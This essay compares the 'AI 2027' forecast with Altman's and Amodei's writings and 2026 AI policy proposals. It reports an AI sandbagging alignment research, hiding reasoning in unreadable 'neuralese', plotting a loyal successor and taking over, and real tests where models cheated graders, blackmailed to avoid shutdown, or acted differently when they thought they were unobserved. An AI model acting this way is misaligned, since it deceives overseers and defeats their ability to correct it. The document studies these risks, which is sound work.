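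OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because a company that automates more of its research can pull further ahead. "AI 2027" measures the effect with a "progress multiplier", which includes the time spent running experiments. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The table follows the text that Manuel reposted, with Kokotajlo's permission, on the Effective Altruism Forum.

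| Date in the story | What the AI can do | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems but is bad at long tasks | 1.5 times normal speed |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better, faster and more cheaply than the best humans | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research, with some human direction | 10 times |
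| August 2027 | AI is better than people at all the thinking that AI research requires | 25 times |
| September 2027 | One copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 times |

If OpenBrain keeps racing, it has superintelligence in general by December 2027.

These multipliers are lower than the number of AI workers might suggest. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which "AI 2027" equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress only quadruples, because faster coding doesn't give the company better research ideas or more chips for experiments. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human thinking speed, and a lack of chips still holds them back. "AI 2027" therefore allows for the chip shortage that could hold up Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers, though its estimate of the effect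 is partly guesswork.

The multiplier also applies only to algorithms, which "AI 2027" estimates account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, so a multiplier of ten makes total progress only about five times faster. Research also runs into diminishing returns. If human researchers would have exhausted a line of research in five to ten years, AI working 100 times faster would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days.

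OpenBrain also makes two technical breakthroughs in early 2027. One is a training loop called iterated distillation and amplification. Engineers let a model spend a lot of computing power on a problem, perhaps by running many copies and keeping the best answers, and then train a new model to reach those answers quickly. They can then repeat the process with the better model. AlphaGo learned to play Go better than any human this way. The method works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, but "AI 2027" predicts that models will become good enough at judging less clear-cut work too. The other breakthrough lets models reason without putting their thoughts into words.

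### Why March 2027?

The date of the superhuman coder matters most in "AI 2027" because everything later in the story depends on it. "AI 2027" bases that date largely on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. METR found that this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every four months from 2024. "AI 2027" estimates that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a little over a year, at 80% reliability. It starts from a horizon of 30 minutes and a doubling time of four months, and assumes that each doubling is 15% easier than the last.

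A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that last assumption. If a working year has 2,000 hours, then going from 30 minutes to a year takes 12 doublings:

| Assumption | Time for 12 doublings | Date, counting from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes seven months | 84 months | April 2032 |
| Every doubling takes four months | 48 months | April 2029 |
| The first takes four months, and each takes 15% less time than the last | 23 months | March 2027 |

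Shrinking doubling times bring the date forward by two years even if the recent, faster trend continues. "AI 2027" gives two reasons to expect this acceleration: for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, and AI will increasingly help with the research. These are sensible arguments for some acceleration, but they don't establish the 15% figure. Taken literally, the assumption also allows an unlimited number of doublings within 27 months, so it can't hold indefinitely.

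METR's trend is open to question. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*, one commenter pointed out that the people whose times METR used for comparison were much worse than the software's maintainers. A participant who otherwise defended the forecast agreed that this was a reason to put less weight on the benchmark.

The full model behind "AI 2027" treats its inputs as uncertain and gives 2027 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2028. The authors' personal medians ranged from 2028 to 2030, all later than the date in the story. They published these figures with the scenario, but readers often took the title as a firm date, so the authors added a prominent note in November 2025 to correct this. They revised their forecasts again in 2026.

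"AI 2027" uses a similar calculation for the next step, from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. Its guess is that people would need about 42 months without AI, and that the multiplier would rise from 5 to 25 along the way. This averages out to a speed-up of about ten, which cuts the time to about four months. If the multiplier rose only from 2 to 5, the step would take about 14 months. The inputs are judgments, and "AI 2027" calls all of them highly uncertain.

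### What goes wrong with Agent-4

The alignment problem is how to get AI to adopt the goals its developers intend. OpenBrain writes its intended goals and rules in a document called the Spec and trains its models to follow it. But the company can't look inside a model to see whether it has adopted the Spec or only learned to behave well when someone is checking.

Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but the trainers can tell honest answers from convincing ones only in a few technical areas. "AI 2027" therefore predicts that training will strengthen whatever leads to high scores, which sometimes includes flattery or hiding failures. Agent-4 comes to treat the rules as a chief executive might treat regulations that reduce profits, mostly complying but preferring to be free of them.

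Agent-3 is already dishonest about things its trainers can't check, but unlike Agent-4, it has no plan to work against the company. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the Spec.

The researchers can't simply read the model's reasoning, because models from Agent-3 onward reason in what "AI 2027" calls "neuralese". Instead of writing out its thoughts, a model feeds long lists of numbers back into itself. Each list can hold more than 1,000 times as much information as a word, but people can't read it.

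"AI 2027" concedes that experts disagree about what goals advanced AI would develop. It also says that if the first AI systems to automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be considerably more optimistic. In April 2025, no leading company appeared to be using neuralese, which people can't read, in its best models, probably because it makes training less efficient. "AI 2027" forecasts that research will solve this inefficiency by April 2027. Much of the scenario's pessimism therefore depends on a fairly specific technical prediction, although it suggests other ways reasoning could become unreadable, such as AI learning to hide messages in harmless-looking text.

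Some evidence supports the broader worry in "AI 2027". OpenAI researchers reported that one of the company's frontier models had cheated the grading system during training, and that they caught it partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. The example supports both parts of the argument, since training had rewarded the wrong behavior and readable reasoning helped people discover it.

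### The vote and the two endings

Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks. This suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Other tests indicate that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover. None of this is proof, but OpenBrain's safety researchers circulate a memo explaining why they are worried. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and amid the public outcry the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

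In the "AI 2027" scenario, a committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. China stole Agent-2 in February, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The safety researchers want to stop, while others argue that a slowdown on inconclusive evidence would give away America's lead.

If OpenBrain keeps racing, its AI persuades the government to do what officials largely wanted to do anyway. In the AI Futures Project's summary of this ending, the United States uses superintelligence to industrialize rapidly and build robots. Once there are enough robots to keep the economy running, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills all humans and sends probes to colonize space.

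In the other ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first shuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, so they have to message one another in English. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work and catch them in contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

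OpenBrain also loses its lead because of the slowdown, and by December 2027 DeepCent's AI is about as capable as its own. But the President has used emergency powers to make other American AI companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raised its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain has an aligned model by January 2028. In February, its extra computing power slowly puts it ahead again, with a new model that is better than top human experts at almost every cognitive task.

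In this ending, a very small group of humans stays in control. The committee that approves changes to the AI's goals has five to ten technology executives and about as many officials, including the President. Some people in the project fantasize about taking over the world, and "AI 2027" discusses at length how an executive could make AI secretly loyal to himself.

*AI 2027* states that its scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its aim is to predict accurately. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would be most likely to leave people in control. They think the committee is right to slow down but don't endorse many of the other decisions. In a passage that *AI 202X* quotes, they call the slowdown ending's technical assumptions about alignment optimistic. *AI 2027* therefore doesn't present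 the two endings as equally likely.

### Altman's posts of January and February

Altman (2025) says in *Reflections*, published in January, that OpenAI is "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He thinks the first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025, and says the company is starting to aim for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". Kokotajlo et al. quote this last phrase in the introduction to "AI 2027", which they present as an answer to what such a future might look like.

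"Three Observations", from February, defines AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. This is looser than Aschenbrenner's standard of an AI that can fully replace an AI researcher. In a footnote, Altman says he doesn't mean to change how the term applies in OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, which suggests that a chief executive has to be more careful in defining it than a former employee does.

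The three observations are about economics:

- A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources, say by ten.
- The price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. As evidence he cites a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is much faster than his own rule.
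- Each equal gain in intelligence is worth far more to society than the last, and the increase is faster than exponential.

The argument depends mostly on the last claim. If each step costs ten times as much as the one before, investors should keep paying only if the value of each step grows at least as fast. Altman believes it does and sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, but he offers no evidence in the post that value grows this fast.

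Altman then imagines a software engineering agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. The agent needs a lot of supervision and doesn't have the best new ideas, but a company could run a million copies. "AI 2027" begins with a similar agent and follows what happens when it works on AI research. Altman compares AI to the transistor, which spread into almost every product and benefited nearly everyone. He worries that the balance of power between capital and labor could "easily get messed up", and suggests giving everyone on Earth an allowance of computing power as one possible remedy.

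### "The Gentle Singularity"

In June Altman wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that the takeoff had started. He said that agents that can do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that can figure out new insights would likely follow in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He predicted that one person would be able to get far more done in 2030 than in 2020, and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

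Altman's forecast relies on several feedback loops. AI helps researchers make better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people still do much of the work. AI also earns money, which pays for more data centers to run more AI. Once people have built the first million humanoid robots, those robots might mine minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centers. As machines take over building data centers, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity.

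He considers faster AI research perhaps the most significant of these. He writes that progress would obviously be quite different if AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which would be speed-ups of 10 and 120 times. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain reaches a speed-up of 10 times in June 2027 and 50 times in September. Altman gives no date and writes "if", but the speed-ups he describes are just as extreme.

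Altman thinks people will cope because they get used to things quickly. Soon after AI amazes them by writing a beautiful paragraph, they wonder when it will write a novel. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to get rich so fast that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. People found new work after the industrial revolution, and he expects them to do so again, partly because they care about other people much more than about machines. He argues that exponential progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, so living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

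Near the end of "The Gentle Singularity", Altman proposes a two-step plan. The first step is to solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what people collectively want in the long term. His example of misalignment is social media feeds, which keep people scrolling at the expense of their long-term preferences. The second step is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country have too much of it. He wants users to have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society sets. He expects some things to "go really wrong", but he trusts society to learn and adapt.

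### Where the two forecasts part

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, jokes that Altman's timeline "seems to be AI 2028". The comparison is fair as far as technology is concerned. Both texts start with coding agents, then move on to AI that speeds up AI research and finally to robots that build more robots. In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", OpenBrain plans to convert a tenth of America's car factories to make 100,000 robots a month. In Altman's essay, robots run the whole supply chain.

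"AI 2027" and "The Gentle Singularity" differ over whether alignment will hold while progress speeds up. Altman's first step is to solve alignment, but he doesn't say how to do it, how long it might take, or what OpenAI should do if it could build superintelligence before solving it. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain faces this choice in October 2027, with a competitor two months behind. Altman doesn't mention a race. His plan assumes success at the point where "AI 2027" predicts failure, but both of his steps are compatible with the scenario and with the view that its race ending is more likely.

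The other disagreement is about how fast society can adapt. Altman expects the future to be manageable partly because progress follows a smooth curve, but smooth progress can still be very fast. The multipliers in "AI 2027" also rise without an enormous jump, yet by September 2027 OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If that pace continued, a law that took a year to pass would come into force after 50 years' worth of algorithmic progress. Altman's best evidence is that people coped easily with the advances of 2020 to 2025, but this is weak evidence of how they would cope if research went 10 or 50 times faster.

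Their disagreement about adaptation also depends on what the companies release. In *Reflections*, Altman argues that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually, so that society has time to adjust. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds its best models because it gains more by using them for research than by selling them. Early in 2027, only about 200 employees, 50 officials and the Chinese spies know Agent-2's full abilities. The public gets a smaller version of Agent-3 in July, and 10% of Americans soon consider an AI a close friend, but the system they are adapting to is less capable than the ones that will decide their future.

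Altman knows more than the AI Futures Project about what OpenAI intended to release. Strong competition may change those intentions, though, and he doesn't discuss whether OpenAI would keep releasing its best models if holding them back gave it a large lead. This part of the disagreement seems the most useful to watch, because outsiders can sometimes find out later how long a company kept a model to itself.

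"AI 2027" also anticipated reassuring essays like "The Gentle Singularity". A footnote calls Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" commendable but cites its "touch grass" remark, and predicts that important people will say similar things even when his "country of geniuses" really exists.

### Mowshowitz's criticism of Altman

Mowshowitz thanks Altman for publishing his views, then responds to the essay almost line by line. He objects most strongly to the plan, which he summarizes as solving alignment, making superintelligence cheap, and muddling through. Altman, he says, doesn't hint that the first step might be hard. The steps may also conflict, because AI that does what humanity collectively wants can't always do what an individual user wants, and Altman doesn't say who would decide between them. Altman calls for a public conversation about limits on what AI will do for users but, in Mowshowitz's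 view, avoids starting it.

Altman also offers reassurance about daily life, writing that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz points out that people did this in 1000 BCE too, so the prediction amounts to saying that they will be alive. He adds that people can adapt to a great deal, but not to being killed or to losing the resources they need to live.

He also rejects the comparison with the industrial revolution. People were still smarter than earlier machines, so they could move to new jobs. If AI is better at everything, it will do the new jobs too. In chess, for example, a person working with a computer could for a while beat a computer playing alone, but eventually the person had nothing to add. The same could happen with the gradual "merge" of people and machines that Altman expects.

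Altman's best defense is that he makes alignment a condition. "The Gentle Singularity" describes what could follow if people solve it, much as Amodei described a world in which everything goes right. Mowshowitz grants that these questions aren't the point of the essay. But Altman also predicts that the transition will probably feel manageable, and he doesn't limit this prediction to the case where alignment works. He therefore needs a reason to expect that alignment will work, but he doesn't give one.

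Mowshowitz is more sympathetic about Altman's vague references to new policies. Any plan for dividing the wealth of a much richer world would offend somebody's deepest values, so proposing one before anyone has to choose would invite attacks for little benefit. He calls this a strong argument. It applies to anyone who writes about the subject, but probably more strongly to a chief executive, because critics can take their anger out on his company.

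Mowshowitz's pessimism isn't fully supported either. He says things will "very clearly" go badly by default, but in this post he mostly points out gaps in Altman's argument, which is easier than showing that disaster is likely. His readers don't all agree about the gaps. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", worried that the social media example gives the wrong impression, because his main fear is that people won't be able to align superintelligence with any goal. Jeffrey Ladish answered that Altman had picked the right target and was only "wildly optimistic" about hitting it.

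Some readers blamed Altman's position for the essay's tone. Daniel Faggella, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doesn't expect the singularity to be at all gentle, but says he can't blame Altman, whose incentives make it hard to say otherwise. Even *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a newsletter that favors rapid technological progress, describes him as "hardly a disinterested observer" and raises the possibility that his timeline is too cheery and too short.

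### Is "AI 2027" just fiction?

"AI 2027" has invented companies, spies, a whistleblower and a close vote, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. Readers may reasonably suspect that it persuades them because it is a good story. Each added detail makes the scenario more vivid but less likely to come true in full. If a scenario needs ten developments and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all ten is about 11%. Precise figures such as a 25-fold speed-up can also make a guess look like a measurement.

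"AI 2027" does not claim that its whole story will happen. In the preface to the printable version, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that "much of this is guesswork". They claim less there than the title suggests, only that it is "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner used the same phrase about AGI by 2027. They compare their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script.

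Because it is written as a story, "AI 2027" also had to specify things that an abstract argument can leave vague, such as who would find out that an AI was deceiving its developers and what they could do about it. It also made predictions that people can check. For instance, it forecast that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which the best agent scored 38% when the forecast was made and a typical skilled person scored 70%. The more general description in "The Gentle Singularity", "impressive but manageable", can't be scored this way.

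This reply works well for the method, but some of the plot is still weak. It's unclear why Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's security and is smarter than its supervisors, would let the committee vote against it. Perhaps it is much better at research than at office politics, but then the slowdown ending depends on a convenient gap in its abilities.

The assumption that one company would dominate also became outdated quickly. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and tells a new story in which OpenBrain's two strongest rivals are only a month behind. With three companies so close, a vote at one would do much less to slow the others. This makes the slowdown ending harder to reach, though it doesn't refute the argument about alignment.

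It seems right to treat "AI 2027" as a forecast about mechanisms and rough dates, with a story attached. The story should persuade readers that a fast takeover is possible, but they can't judge from it how likely one is.

### How candid are they?

| | "AI 2027", April | "The Gentle Singularity", June |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Superintelligence in December 2027 in the race ending; authors' medians for a superhuman coder are 2028 to 2030 | Humanity is "close" to superintelligence; robots doing real-world tasks perhaps in 2027 |
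| Main risk | AI takeover; a small group seizing power | Misaligned AI; concentrated access; lost jobs |
| Policy ask | None; the authors promise recommendations later | Solve alignment, then spread access; start a public conversation about limits |
| Dates or probabilities? | Yes | Half |
| Worst outcome? | Yes | Half |
| Own side's failures? | Half | No |
| Says what it leaves out? | Yes | No |

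The former insider's group does better on all four checks. Its clearest advantage is on dates, because giving a median commits it to a probability. Altman names years but attaches only "likely" and "may" to them. On the worst outcome, he mentions lost jobs and says that even a small misalignment could do great harm across hundreds of millions of users, but he never says what would happen if a superintelligence were misaligned. "AI 2027" describes human extinction, though it doesn't give a probability for either ending.

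"AI 2027" gets half marks for reporting failures because it admits that Kokotajlo's earlier scenario got many things wrong but doesn't list the errors, and it calls the scenario surprisingly successful overall. It also states what it leaves out, including its own policy recommendations.

Altman does not say what happens if the first step of his plan fails. His essay is short, but one sentence would have been enough, and he had room to explain how much electricity and water a ChatGPT query uses.

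Employment plausibly explains that omission, because a chief executive who wrote that his product might kill everyone would have to explain why he was still building it. It less convincingly explains the pessimism of "AI 2027", because Kokotajlo's co-authors had never worked at a frontier AI company and they put their names to the same forecast.

Altman can be frank about some failures. In *Reflections* he describes how OpenAI's board fired him by surprise in November 2023, and calls it "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". That would fully meet the third check if the post were a forecast. But the firing was already public and he shares the blame with the board, so this admission hurt him less than revealing a problem with one of OpenAI's models that the public hadn't heard about would have.

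## January to June 2026: executives' warnings grow as the "AI 2027" authors revise their dates

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published seven months after "The Gentle Singularity", Amodei described five ways AI could do great harm, including by turning on people. By June he wanted the American government to be able to block the release of dangerous models. Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project moved the dates in "AI 2027" later, and then earlier again.

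### Five risks

Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country around 2027. They would think ten times as fast as everyone else. He then lists what a national security adviser should worry about.

| Risk | What could happen | Main remedies he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI develops dangerous aims of its own and overpowers people | Better training, research into how models work inside, public reporting of problems, transparency laws |
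| Misuse for destruction | A terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon | Filters on models, screening of DNA orders, better vaccines and early detection |
| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI for surveillance, propaganda or automated warfare | No advanced chips for China, legal limits on democratic governments, scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment; fortunes large enough to control politics | Better data, help for workers, philanthropy, progressive taxes |
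| Indirect effects | Very fast scientific progress, or dependence on AI, harms people in ways nobody planned | Using trustworthy AI to anticipate the problems |

Some of the remedies conflict. If democracies take their time to build AI safely, authoritarian countries may catch up, and the tools democracies need to defend themselves could also help their governments repress people. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democratic governments with advanced AI.

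Of AI's destructive uses, biology worries Amodei most. The few people who can make a biological weapon usually have a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, so they seldom want to. AI could give the same ability to someone who does want to. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. The company added filters to block answers that could help someone make such a weapon, which in some models take up close to 5% of running costs. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most would-be killers lack the patience for a project lasting months, or don't want a weapon that may infect them too. He accepts that this might be true but calls it "very flimsy protection".

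He writes that powerful AI could be only one to two years away, as he had said in "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. The earliest date he gave then was 2026, but one to two years from January 2026 means 2027 or 2028. By repeating the interval, he made his earliest date about a year later without calling it a revision. He also became more confident about the years after that. In 2024 he had said that powerful AI might take much longer, and now he sees "a very strong chance" that it comes in the next few years.

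Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all. But the author thought the prediction was unlikely to come true, and he wanted a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check along the way. He thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion.

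### Neither impossible nor inevitable

Amodei rejects two opposite views of the autonomy risk. One is that AI will do only what its developers train it to do, so it can't rebel any more than a robot vacuum can. He thinks the evidence already refutes this, because models have deceived their users, cheated on tests and tried blackmail.

The other view is that advanced AI will inevitably seek power. On this view, developers train a model on many tasks, and gaining power or resources helps with most of them. The model therefore learns to seek power in general, and takes control from people once it is capable enough. Amodei objects that this treats "a vague conceptual argument" as proof. He says it assumes that a model pursues only one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from.

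He accepts a weaker version of the argument, in which training is unpredictable and produces many strange behaviors, some of which will be persistent, well organized and destructive. For instance, a model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to punish humanity for eating animals. The overall risk can be serious even if each scenario is unlikely.

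Amodei's best evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests. When researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. In another experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them find flaws in the tasks. The cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments, so it is less open to the criticism that such experiments are artificial. Amodei argues that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed.

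Most of this is compatible with "AI 2027". Kokotajlo and his co-authors didn't claim that AI takeover was inevitable, and Agent-4 becomes dishonest through the kind of training mistake Amodei describes. Amodei's objection applies better to what Agent-4 does next, when it pursues its aims consistently enough to plan its own successor. He doubts that anyone can predict such behavior from theory.

He also criticizes "doomerism", by which he means quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, including the belief that disaster is certain. He says some of the "least sensible voices" of 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and that this led to a backlash. He names nobody, so readers can't tell whether he would include Kokotajlo.

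Amodei bases part of his case on his work in AI. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories turn out to be wrong. This may well be true, but outsiders can't easily check it, and it doesn't show how large the risk is. He calls misalignment a real risk "with a measurable probability" but gives no figure. He says only that the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act decisively.

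### Half of entry-level office jobs

In 2024 Amodei expected most people to keep their jobs for some time by doing the parts that AI couldn't. In January 2026 he treated this as a temporary stage, using farming as an example. Plows and threshing machines at first made farm workers more productive, but eventually machines did nearly everything and the workers moved to factories.

Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same path, because it is improving faster than people can retrain and can do many kinds of mental work at once. Someone who loses a job in finance therefore can't easily move to law or consulting. AI would also be good at whatever new jobs appear, which is the objection Mowshowitz had raised to Altman's comparison with the industrial revolution. Where AI still falls short, companies measure the gap and train the next model to close it. Some economists would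 reply that people can always specialize in what they are relatively best at. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even tiny costs of dealing with people could make it not worthwhile, and wages could be very low.

He first forecast in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. This is more specific than most executives' writing about work because it includes a group, a share and a deadline of 2030. But "could" makes it hard to score, and in a footnote he says that AI will "disrupt" these jobs, which might mean only that they change a lot.

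He suggests that companies steer their customers towards doing more with the same staff, and consider paying employees who no longer produce anything of economic value. He expects that governments will have to tax the winners in the end, and warns billionaires that if they don't support a good version of the tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He sees all of this as a way to buy time, because he thinks AI will eventually be able to do everything.

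In January, Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. The most he hopes for is to deny those countries chips for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully. Eight months later, he argues for slower progress.

### OpenAI's new social contract

On 6 April, OpenAI's global affairs team published a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Altman told Axios (2026) that superintelligence was so close and so disruptive that America needed a new social contract on the scale of the New Deal. He expected job losses and social upheaval, and possibly machines that people can't control, but he named cyberattacks and biological attacks as the two most immediate threats. He thought a world-shaking cyberattack that year was "totally possible".

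Most of the paper is about money and work. If AI replaces workers, governments will collect less in payroll taxes, which pay for Social Security and other programs. OpenAI therefore suggests higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps a tax on automated labor. A public wealth fund, partly funded by AI companies, would give every citizen a share in the growth. Unemployment benefits and cash assistance would rise automatically when job losses from AI passed a set level, and fall when conditions improved. OpenAI also suggests trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, and a "right to AI" that would make access affordable for workers, schools and small businesses. This last idea follows Altman's 2024 post, in which he worried most that only the rich would have enough AI.

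The safety proposals go further than anything in Altman's two essays. OpenAI wants companies to have a way to report safety incidents, and governments to prepare "coordinated playbooks to contain dangerous AI systems", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). The company acknowledges that such systems might act on their own and copy themselves, making them hard to recall, which is roughly the scenario missing from "The Gentle Singularity".

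But the proposals commit OpenAI to little. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page on which OpenAI introduces the paper, calls them "intentionally early and exploratory". The company offered research grants of up to $100,000 and had received more than 400 responses by June. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* praises the proposals as more visionary and comprehensive than anything governments had produced. Other commentators were more suspicious of OpenAI's motives. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points to growing competition and a coming stock market listing. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* describes the proposals as an appeal to the Democrats, who might win the midterm elections.

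The strongest criticisms compare the paper with the political spending of OpenAI's leaders. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who liked the concrete suggestions about auditing and incident reports. But Calvin also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It was campaigning against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought the ideas needed so much political work that publishing them vaguely amounted to "cover for regulatory nihilism". He suggested that the industry spend its lobbying money on this agenda instead. That would be a fair test of whether the company means what it proposes, since publishing ideas costs almost nothing.

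### Who could stop a release?

Until 2026, Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency. It supported the RAISE Act and similar laws in California and Illinois, which make large AI companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have forced companies to do a lot of pointless work while missing the real risks. Transparency would produce evidence that lawmakers could use to write better rules.

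By June he thought the evidence had arrived. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and thinks serious autonomy risks may not be far behind. So he now wants the government to treat advanced AI models as it treats aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they can fly. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four risks:

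- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- automated research that could make the other three worse

If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block its release. The testers could be officials or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. He also wants safeguards to stop officials from using this power to reward or punish companies for political reasons, and he wants companies to protect their models from theft.

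OpenAI published its own framework in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the framework would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then prevent states from making their own. OpenAI was proposing to base national rules partly on the law whose author Brockman's committee had opposed. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the framework also includes independent audits, whistleblower protections and security requirements. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated through a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the center's job would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments", according to a line Mowshowitz quotes. He still thought the document was much better than he had expected.

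By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the dangers that testers should look for and on much economic policy. Both Amodei and OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains and incentives for companies to keep their workers. The companies disagreed about what should happen when a model fails. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could read a bad report and release the model anyway, perhaps with legal or political consequences. Employment can't explain this difference, since a veto on releases could hurt both chief executives' companies.

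Amodei writes about blocking a model's release or deployment, but he doesn't say whether this would cover a company's internal use of the model. This gap matters in the "AI 2027" scenario, where OpenBrain gains most from models it keeps to itself and uses for research. Testing whether a model can automate research would help only if it happened before internal use began.

The tests may also be unreliable. In January, Amodei wrote that testing a model before release is "not firm ground to stand on" for detecting misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested, and another model behaved worse after researchers altered its internals to make it believe it was not being evaluated. Testing is likely to work better for hacking or biology, where examiners need to measure what a model can do. For loss of control, they also need to find out how it will behave when it believes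 it is unobserved.

Amodei accepts that stronger measures may become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He isn't asking for them yet because, as he argued in 2024, it is hard to write good rules for a danger before knowing what it looks like. But he also says that Congress can take several years to act, that powerful AI is likely within a year or two if current trends continue, and that even the measures policymakers were then considering were at least a year behind. If all of this is right, a law that Congress starts writing once the worse danger is visible will probably come too late. He wants to lay the foundations for a faster response, but he doesn't describe a trigger that would bring the stronger rules into force.

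### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, four months before Amodei asked for a government veto, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. The company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

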